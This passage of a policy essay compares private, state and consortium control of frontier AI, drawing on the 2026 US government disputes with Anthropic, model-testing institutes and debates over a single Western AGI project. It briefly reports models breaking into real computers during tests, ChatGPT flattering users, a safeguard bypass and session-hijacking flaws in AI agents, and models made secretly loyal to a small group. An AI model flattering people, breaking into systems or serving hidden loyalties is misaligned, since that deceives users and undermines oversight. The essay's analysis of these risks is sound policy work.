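| Risk covered | An "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a system | "Any person" manipulating a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
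| First ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

Lin found that the government had broken the law in several ways. It had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk although the company did not fit the definition, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had punished it for its opinions, wanting "to make a public example out of Anthropic". She struck down the ban on contractors and blocked the President's order to the agencies. Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, and the designation under the 2018 law did remain in force.

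The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation a month later. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic could not access a model once it was installed, but it shaped the behaviour of each new version, and the military would need new versions.

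That reasoning would cover any AI company, since all of them shape their models through training. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier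 faults the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words supported a different reading (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026)).

The government sought Anthropic's help while fighting the company in court. In April 2026 Anthropic offered selected organizations a model called Mythos for finding and repairing security flaws. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA had begun to use it. Government lawyers defended the designation on 19 May while officials were working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's interest in Mythos makes it hard to believe that all of its officials saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

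The courts gave Anthropic some protection, and Lin first ruled within a month. But the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, and most contractors are much smaller.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5, which was available to the public, and the more capable Mythos 5. The controls required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use them. Because American export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology on American soil as a "deemed export", the rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company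 had no reliable way to check nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm knew of no earlier American use of export controls like this one. A senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said dealing with it had created a lack of trust (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

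The department first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

The US government had shown that it could take a frontier model off the market immediately without owning any part of the company. The FAA, by comparison, took months to ground the 737 MAX. If the weakness in Fable 5 was as serious as officials believed, the withdrawal was a quick and successful safety intervention, because the company made security commitments and customers lost access for less than three weeks.

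The export rule was a poor fit for the danger, though, because an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness without breaking the rule. A rule about foreigners led to a general recall only because Anthropic could not check passports. The government has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether the recall was necessary. Because the recall came during the Pentagon lawsuits, some people were bound to see it as another punishment.

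Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Congress has not passed such a statute. Under state laws such as California's, developers at least know in advance what they must do.

### A classified test for dangerous models

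On 2 June, ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler way for the government to examine new models. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, were to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days.

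The arrangement is voluntary and creates no licence, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports. However, developers cannot opt out of the NSA testing that determines whether a model is covered, according to Breaking Defense (2026). After 12 June, declining to share a covered model would have seemed riskier, because every developer had seen what the Commerce Department could do by letter. Sobhan reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

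The agencies had until 1 August to design the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The government therefore had no agreed standard to apply to Fable 5 when it caused alarm in June.

The director of the NSA makes the final decision on each model after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the director heads an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. There are good reasons for the choice. Few other agencies know as much about hacking, and if the test were public, attackers would learn which abilities to look for and developers would learn which answers to train into their models. But the NSA also uses hacking tools, so it has an interest in the abilities it is judging.

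The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the same director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role. The Federation also objects that the "trusted partners" who get early access to a covered model are chosen without published criteria.

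It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from AI developers. But they rely on defence contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the Pentagon. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and the public would still have to take the result on trust.

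### A public share of the companies

Some politicians wanted the government to own part of the companies as well as supervise them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 per cent public stake. President Trump held talks about public ownership, and OpenAI reportedly offered a 5 per cent stake. By December none of this had changed who controlled the two leading laboratories.

Even a large stake might not have given the government control over releases. Anthropic's class A shares carry just under half the vote, so a government that held half of those shares would have about a quarter of the vote. At the value implied by the OpenAI Foundation's holding in October 2025, 5 per cent of OpenAI was worth about $25 billion. A stake of that size would be worth a lot to the public, but it would give the government no say over a release unless the shares came with special rights.

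The Trump administration had already tried both kinds of ownership in other industries. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. Two months earlier it had obtained a "golden share" in US Steel, which carries no stake in the profits but lets the President veto decisions such as closing certain plants. The golden share is the more relevant model for safety, because a similar share in an AI company could include a veto over releases. A President could also use that veto for political reasons.

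Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, went further than Sanders and called for a full state takeover. One argument for this from the 2026 disputes is that if frontier AI can affect how wars are fought and how closely a government can watch its citizens, elected officials should decide how it is used, and a private company's terms of service are a poor substitute for law. Hegseth used nearly the same argument against Anthropic. But if the government had owned Claude in February, nobody would have been in a position to refuse him, because the two restrictions existed only in a contract with a separate company. Congress could write such restrictions into law for a state laboratory, but a takeover without that law would remove the existing safeguard before another was in place.

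Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which opposed government control in 2026, has argued for years that people should be free to develop new technology without asking permission first, and that governments should deal with harms as they arise. This approach suits products whose harms are visible and reversible, such as a flattering chatbot. It is less convincing for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, where one failure may do too much damage before anyone can respond. Thierer's position is stronger as a warning about who would grant permission, because Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon suggests that officials may use the power to grant it to settle a contract dispute.

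In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout of the industry because the country had at least five frontier companies, and others would take the place of any that failed. The same reasoning counts against merging them into one state project, which would have no replacement. NASA benefited from having a second supplier when Starliner's thrusters failed. Yet in 2026 the government did not treat the companies as interchangeable. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had plenty of other suppliers, but he also threatened to conscript it, and other agencies then sought out its newest model.

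### Where governments have done well

Lockwood doubted that the government could hire enough AI experts to build a frontier model, but Britain has hired enough to test such models. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tests models for dangerous abilities and tries to break their safeguards, often before release, and it gives away its testing software.

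OpenAI said in September 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. It also said that the institute's American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. Combined with another technique, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI has an interest in seeming cooperative, but it is unflattering for the company to admit that outsiders broke its safeguards.

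The testers rely on the companies' consent and cannot block a release. This may be one reason the relationship is good, since a company shares more with an adviser than with someone who can shut it down. An institute that could forbid a model would probably also need a legal right of entry. Testing takes far fewer people and chips than building does, so Britain's success is much stronger evidence for public oversight of private laboratories than for a public laboratory.

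The US Energy Department has tried a closer partnership. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up research by combining AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. Signing up so many competitors within weeks was an achievement, and the government could offer them its supercomputers and data. But the companies supplied the frontier models, so Genesis does not show that the department could build one.

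It was also vulnerable to politics. Within three months of the December announcement, the same department's nuclear weapons agency had issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and paused other work that used its models. According to Lin's ruling, this followed from the President's order, and nothing in the record suggests the agency had found anything wrong with Claude. A US-led consortium would face the same risk if one member's leader could expel a company overnight.

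### One administration or any government

Some of these faults come from the particular people in office. Another President might not have used social media to announce a ban, called a supplier's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", or let officials write the justification afterwards. Lin found that the government had retaliated against a critic, which many governments would not have done, or their lawyers would have prevented. Hegseth's conduct should not be treated as typical of state ownership, nor Boeing's as typical of private ownership.

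Other faults would probably survive an election. Any large government has departments with different aims, so one may blacklist a company that another depends on. Any government will want to keep tests of cyberweapons secret, which makes its judgements hard to check. And a government that buys a technology and regulates it will be tempted to use its regulatory powers to get better terms.

The courts can also turn one administration's behaviour into a lasting power. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, every later Secretary will be able to exclude an AI company for restrictions it openly puts in its contracts, whatever the company's motives. Even an official who never threatens to use this power will have an advantage in negotiations because of it.

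Anthropic could resist because it was a separate company with its own money, lawyers and customers. A state laboratory could not have sued its own department over the same two restrictions, and its director would have had to comply or resign. Employees might have gone to Congress or the press, but secrecy laws could have made that a crime. The Pentagon dispute is therefore stronger evidence against nationalized development than against public oversight, even though the officials who mishandled it were acting only as a customer.

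## What the cases share and where they differ

No arrangement has a good record on safety, accountability and security together. The table below grades each case by how strong the evidence is that the arrangement caused the result. An A means researchers compared many facilities and seriously tried to rule out other causes. A B means a weaker comparison, or a thorough public inquiry into one institution. A C means the record is short, partly secret or missing much of what matters. The grades do not measure how closely a case resembles AI, so the AI companies get a C even though their record is direct evidence.

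| Arrangement | Case | Safety | Accountability | Security | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Boeing's 737 MAX | Two crashes killed 346 people, though flying stayed very safe overall | Investigators found the cause; prosecutors settled | Not examined | B |
| Private | US nuclear plants | One partial meltdown; no clear harm from a stronger profit motive | A regulator can close a plant; INPO keeps its grades private | Not examined | B |
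| Private | Nursing homes under private equity | Deaths of short-stay patients rose 11% | Families struggled to judge quality | Not examined | A |
| Private | Microsoft's stolen key | Not examined | A public review within a year, but no fine | A customer noticed the intrusion first | B |
| Private | Frontier AI companies | Models broke into real computers during tests | Fast correction of visible faults; weaker promises over time | At or below RAND's level 3 | C |
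| Private, state as customer | NASA's crew capsules | No deaths; one capsule came back empty | NASA took 21 months to classify the mishap | Little evidence | C |
| Private, state as customer and regulator | US disputes with Anthropic | Officials took a model off the market at once | Two courts disagreed; key evidence is unpublished | Little evidence | C |
| Consortium | Intelsat | Little evidence | The United States needed some allied votes for large decisions | The United States kept its rocket technology out | C |
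| Consortium | Urenco | Little evidence | Partners could not make the Dutch follow the rules | Khan took centrifuge secrets | C |
| State | US nuclear weapons | No accidental nuclear explosion, but heavy contamination | Some failures stayed secret for decades | Spies copied the bomb; trespassers reached Y-12 | B |
| State | Space shuttle | NASA lost two of 135 flights | Public inquiries found the causes | Little evidence | B |
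| State | Public utilities and hospitals | Slightly more violations than private ones | Regulators fined public power plants and hospitals less often | Not examined | B |
| State | Chernobyl | A reactor exploded | Operators never heard about known faults | Not examined | C |
| State | NSA and CIA | Not examined | Little or no official account | Both lost hacking tools, and their own monitoring missed it | C |

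The only study graded A compares private owners with one another. Comparisons of public and private ownership rest on single cases and on the modest differences that Konisky and Teodoro found among utilities, power plants and hospitals. Only two of the institutions are consortia, and neither provides much evidence about safety, so anyone who prefers a consortium is relying mainly on argument. The security column consists almost entirely of failures because investigators looked at security only after a theft or break-in, so an agency that quietly stopped a spy would not appear in the table.

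### Builders and overseers

Many of the worst failures happened where the people who wanted the product also judged whether it was safe. The Atomic Energy Commission judged the safety of its own weapons plants, the Soviet state judged its own reactors, and the CIA's weapons makers judged their own network. Boeing's employees judged Boeing's planes on behalf of the FAA. The fault was much the same whether a government or a company owned the institution. Outsiders did better. Independent investigators traced both 737 MAX crashes to one piece of software, and a government panel corrected Microsoft's account of its own breach.

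Several cases don't fit the conclusion that separating the builder from the overseer matters more than who owns the project. NASA and Thiokol were separate organizations, and NASA's engineers understood the booster joint better than Thiokol's did, but NASA also wanted to launch. At Hanford, the contractor asked for more caution and the government refused. In 2026 the Pentagon was separate from Anthropic, but it used a security law to win a contract dispute. In all three cases, the overseer was also the customer. INPO is a different kind of exception, because its inspectors come from the industry they inspect and still seem to do the job well, backed by a government regulator. Intelsat's American member both managed the system and held a majority of the votes, and nothing went badly wrong, but telephone satellites aren't dangerous.

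Nursing homes are the strongest counterexample. They had the same kind of regulation before and after private equity funds bought them, but more patients died afterwards. American reactors also kept their regulator when they changed owners, and they became no less safe. Ownership can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all when oversight stays the same. Nobody has compared similar owners under different kinds of overseer, so the record can't show whether ownership or oversight matters more.

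The comparison does support a narrower claim, that oversight works better when the overseer gains nothing from the output, understands the work and can stop it. The overseer also has to know what is going on. The FAA's certification engineers didn't know what was going on with MCAS, and Urenco's other governments didn't know what was going on with Khan. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how to balance power in the age of AI, suggests independent oversight bodies that can subpoena evidence, which would help overseers get the information they need.

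### Secrecy and correction

Hidden failures lasted much longer than visible ones. This was true of the state's weapons plants and of OpenAI, which began correcting ChatGPT's flattery within days but kept quiet about the breach of its internal forum.

But some secret work went well. Engineers at the weapons laboratories made bombs safer behind closed doors, and INPO hides its grades from the public, partly so that plant staff will speak frankly. Openness also failed in several cases. NASA's managers knew about the foam strikes. Medicare publishes ratings of nursing homes, but patients hardly respond to them. Anyone can see regulators' figures on public water systems, but the systems still miss their tests. Nobody hid the earlier incident in Ohio, but the operators at Three Mile Island never got a clear warning about it.

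These exceptions suggest that publication matters less than whether the facts reach somebody with both the power and a reason to act. INPO's grades reach chief executives and insurers, while the Green Run's measurements reached nobody who could act for the people living downwind. An AI developer might therefore have good reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret from the public, but not from everyone outside the project.

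### Rivals and deadlines

Competition led Boeing, which was losing sales to Airbus, to rush, and it led AI companies to loosen their safety frameworks. It also made builders more careful, or at least gave their customers an alternative. NASA could bring Starliner home empty because SpaceX had a working capsule. OpenAI and Anthropic published unflattering results from tests of each other's models, and private equity owners increased nursing hours at nursing homes that had many competitors.

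Builders without commercial rivals hurried too. Presidents and Congress set the shuttle's schedule, and Chernobyl's operators ran a delayed test with a crew that had not prepared for it. Public water managers missed tests even though they had no rivals and no obvious reason to hurry. Competition also did not make Microsoft adopt protections that other large cloud companies apparently had. Rivalry played no visible part in the Khan case.

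States competing with each other have a reason to hurry, as the Manhattan Project did, but they have no customers to lose by being careless. Foreign states can sometimes expose an accident, as Sweden did after Chernobyl, but they seldom learn about the shortcuts that came before it. A government that merged its AI companies into one project would probably still feel pressure from foreign rivals to hurry, without domestic competition to discourage carelessness.

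### What is different about AI

Security matters more for AI than it did in most of these cases because models can be copied. Nobody can revoke a stolen model, so evidence about preventing theft is more useful than evidence about responding to it. Software does have a safety advantage, since a company can replace a faulty model on its own servers far faster than Boeing could repair the 737 MAX.

When staff are hard to replace, owning a lab gives less control over it, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. A government that took over the weights would have to match the employees' pay or give them another reason to stay.

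Private capital removes one traditional argument for state projects, which is that only governments will fund them. In the 1940s no company would have paid to build a bomb that only the government could buy. But on 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

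Fast AI progress strains every kind of overseer. The problem with Thiokol's joint was known for almost nine years before Challenger, which was long enough to fix it. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in one year. Bostrom compares governing very fast progress to running a military campaign, where commanders must use their judgement because nobody can write rules quickly enough. The result then depends more on who holds the key posts, whether in a company or a ministry. Governments can speed up some things when they try. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. She recommends something similar for AI, though a fast warning helps only if the person who receives it is willing to act.

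The largest difference is the size of the possible harm. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of doing $15 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $150 billion, but the shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $15 billion, a tenth of the total, even if the courts work perfectly. A state can raise more money through taxes, but some of the taxpayers would be the victims, and no payment compensates the dead. Boeing and NASA learned from their accidents, but a large enough disaster would leave nobody able to learn from it. Evidence about how well institutions recover is therefore of limited use here.

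### The cost of changing hands

Any plan to move away from today's companies has to start with what they are worth. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, values Anthropic at $1.3 trillion. The summary in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives about $1.75 trillion at the same closing price of $97.17, probably because it counts more of the shares. Even the lower figure is six and a half times the $200 billion a year that Congress spends on research and development. Even if most of the money spent buying the company were only a transfer, taxpayers would have to agree to it. Anthropic also offered 980 million shares to the public, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the listing has given more people a reason to oppose a cheap takeover, as Bostrom hoped share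 ownership would.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose waiting to nationalize the companies until their price falls. They would split each failed company in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and public bodies would run its data centres like electricity and water utilities, with regulated charges. The government would not bail out investors or executives. Researchers would get civil service pay, and those who wanted more could leave.

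A takeover after a collapse would avoid much of the expense, and staff would have fewer places to go. But the collapse hasn't happened. Three months after the essay appeared, investors gave Anthropic more money than any company had ever raised in a listing. The essay also argues that leading models are nearly interchangeable and that free ones are only months behind. If so, the case for a takeover is weaker, because the state would be buying something that quickly loses value. The essay calls for public laboratories to give up the pursuit of AGI and limit spending on training, so it is a plan for useful public AI more than for controlling the frontier.

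Delay could be a bigger problem than the purchase price. Algon (2025), whose comparison of proposals in *Open Global Investment* draws partly on Bostrom's views, estimates that Bostrom's company model would take months to set up and that a state project or a "CERN for AGI" would take years. These are guesses, but NASA's experience supports them. After NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, nine years passed before an American spacecraft carried its astronauts again. The Army's handover to the Atomic Energy Commission went much faster, but the government already owned everything being transferred. A nationalized AI project that lost even one year would probably fall behind foreign developers. That might please people who want AI to slow down, but not officials who founded the project to win a race.

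### Who owns it and how many there are

Arguments about nationalization often confuse who owns frontier AI projects with how many there are. Under private ownership, a single company could be the only developer. Bostrom describes one version of his model in which the government helps a single corporation absorb its competitors and another in which several companies compete, and he doesn't choose between them. A state can also run competing projects. The US government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a rival. Belfield expects his allied partnership to reduce the number of Western frontier projects from perhaps four to one, which would concentrate power however the members divided ownership.

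Some people think a single government project is inevitable. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted one in some form by 2027 or 2028. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* answers that AGI may become an ingredient in thousands of products, more like electricity than a bomb, and that governments can keep their military secrets without owning the whole industry that supplies them. In 2026 the US government behaved more like a powerful customer than an owner, which fits the second view better, though Aschenbrenner's prediction could still come true.

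### The case against a single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest discussion of how many projects there should be. Davidson and Hadshar define centralizing as merging the Western projects or shutting down all but the leader, and examine its effects on racing, security and power.

A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. The gain might be modest, because teams inside it could still race one another, regulation could also slow down separate companies, and companies sometimes compete to look safer. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to pause when the work became dangerous. But China might centralize in response, bureaucracy could use up some of the lead, and pausing a project founded to beat China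 would be politically difficult.

On security, a single project would have fewer systems to defend and closer help from the government, but it would also be the most valuable target in the world, so attacks might come earlier and be more determined. It might also have more staff. In the authors' example, three laboratories with 100 staff each become a national effort with 1,000, any of whom could be a spy. They think centralizing would do more to protect models from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to get past strong defences and would have an even stronger motive to try.

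Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion depends mostly on power. With several projects, competitors have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. They also have to sell good models to the public, because somebody else will if they don't. A single project could keep its best model to itself. It would be closely tied to the President, and a small group could more easily train the model to be secretly loyal to them. Its designers could write in checks, such as a duty to let many companies sell the model, but those in charge could later drop a rule more easily than they could get rid of a competitor. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralizing would do more harm than good, though they stress how uncertain they are. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between the two arrangements.

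Forethought has also published a different view. Its international proposal attributes most of the gains to a project that has a monopoly on AGI and also stops the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone can design such a project, since Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan with strong enough checks.

### The replies

Readers of the online version raised several objections. One reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds some dangerous balls. If a single dangerous system could overwhelm all the safe ones, the world should draw as few times as possible, and more projects mean more draws even if nobody is racing. The authors answered that more projects also mean more attempts to solve the problem, and that one careful laboratory could share a solution with the others or prove that the danger was real.

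The number of draws matters less the more alike the projects are. Four independent projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, give an 18.5 per cent chance overall. If the companies use similar methods and would fail in the same way, the chance stays near 5 per cent however many there are. In the summer of 2026 four companies admitted to similar accidents in their tests, which suggests their failures are far from independent.

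The same reader argued that a spy who has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model from one well-defended project might have only a 33 per cent chance against each of three companies, but would still get at least one model 70 per cent of the time (1 − 0.67³). One author replied that the US government could probably bring between two and five projects up to the fourth of RAND's five security levels, or perhaps the fifth. Two years later the companies were still at or below the third.

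Another objection, which the paper accepts, is that one project is easier to stop because fewer people have to agree. The export controls of June 2026 weaken this point a little, since officials immediately halted a private company's model without owning the company. They would have had to do this several times to halt the whole industry.

Other readers doubted that a single project would be as well run as the best of several companies, or feared what a particular President would do with it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds a reason to worry about any project founded to win the race. It argues that AGI brings several separate dangers, including misuse by its owners, and that solving one does not solve the others. A racing project gives all of them less attention.

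The evidence since 2024 is mixed for Davidson and Hadshar. The companies' weaker safety promises count against the pair's hope that rivals would compete to be safe, while the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports their fear of tying AI too closely to the government. In a later exchange, one of them had become more worried about racing but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and probably also better than six.

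### Two vetoes

Bostrom makes a different argument for keeping the company and the state apart. His argument would apply even if there were only one company. When a company develops AI under a government, both have to approve before anything goes ahead, which he calls a kind of dual veto. In a state project, only the government has to approve.

Suppose a government and a company would each approve a harmful use of AI one time in five. If they decide independently, both approve only 4 per cent of the time. But the government can pressure the company. If threats made the company give way in half the cases where it would have refused, harmful uses would get through 12 per cent of the time. Rival companies have a similar effect. A government that could ask four independent companies until one agreed would also succeed about 12 per cent of the time, or 0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁴). Hegseth tried both methods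 when he threatened Anthropic and told it he had other suppliers. Competition therefore weakens a company's veto, although it helps in other ways. Bostrom himself notes that one company may fill the gap when another holds back.

A veto also helps only against actions that somebody proposes. It would have helped against the Green Run, but it wouldn't have made Boeing repeat its analysis of MCAS. If neither the company nor the government wants to pay for a safety test, giving each of them a veto won't get the test done.

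Critics whom Algon cites doubt that the US government could credibly promise to leave a company alone. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely his model is to come about, not how desirable it would be. That reply doesn't help much in comparing real institutions. If the government wouldn't keep its promise, the comparison should be between a state project and the realistic version of his model, which has a weaker second veto.

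### Theft against abuse of power

An example with invented numbers shows how these judgements combine. If four companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing a frontier model to thieves in a given year, the chance that at least one loses a model is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent. If a single state project has a 10 per cent chance because it faces stronger attackers, the overall risk is still 8.5 percentage points lower.

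The state project may also make abuse of power more likely, such as officials using the model to escape elections. If such abuse is h times as harmful as a theft, the project's advantage disappears once the extra yearly risk of abuse reaches 8.5/h percentage points. If h is 5, that is 1.7 percentage points.

| Change to the example | Risk of theft, companies | Risk of theft, state | State's advantage | Extra abuse risk that cancels it |
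|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 10% | 8.5 points | 1.7 points |
| State risk of 5% | 18.5% | 5% | 13.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Abuse twice as harmful as theft | 18.5% | 10% | 8.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Abuse 20 times as harmful | 18.5% | 10% | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Company risk of 2% each | 7.8% | 10% | −2.2 points | No advantage to cancel |
| Two companies | 9.75% | 10% | −0.25 points | No advantage to cancel |
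| One flaw exposes all four companies together | 5% | 10% | −5 points | No advantage to cancel |

The state project loses its advantage if there are two companies instead of four, or if the companies would all be robbed through the same flaw. The advantage also disappears if the state's model is so much more capable that its theft would do twice the damage, because the 10 per cent risk then counts as 20. The advantage comes from having fewer projects, not from state ownership. A single private company's 5 per cent risk would be 13.5 percentage points lower than the four companies' combined risk and 5 points lower than the state's.

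Counting accidents can reverse the result again. Suppose that losing control of a model is ten times as harmful as a theft. If a single project reduced that risk by one point, its advantage would grow from 8.5 to 18.5, and it would take 3.7 extra points of abuse to cancel it. If the project instead raced China harder and increased the risk by one point, it would be worse than the companies even without counting abuse. Davidson and Hadshar differ here from the reader with the urn. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, lower than many of their readers do, and say that a higher figure could outweigh their concern about power.

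Outsiders can refine the theft figures by hiring people to try to break in, and they can study whether the companies share weaknesses. No comparable test exists for whether a future government would abuse a monopoly on frontier AI. Two people could therefore agree on every theft figure and still prefer different arrangements, because one thinks the extra risk of abuse is half a percentage point a year and the other thinks it is three.
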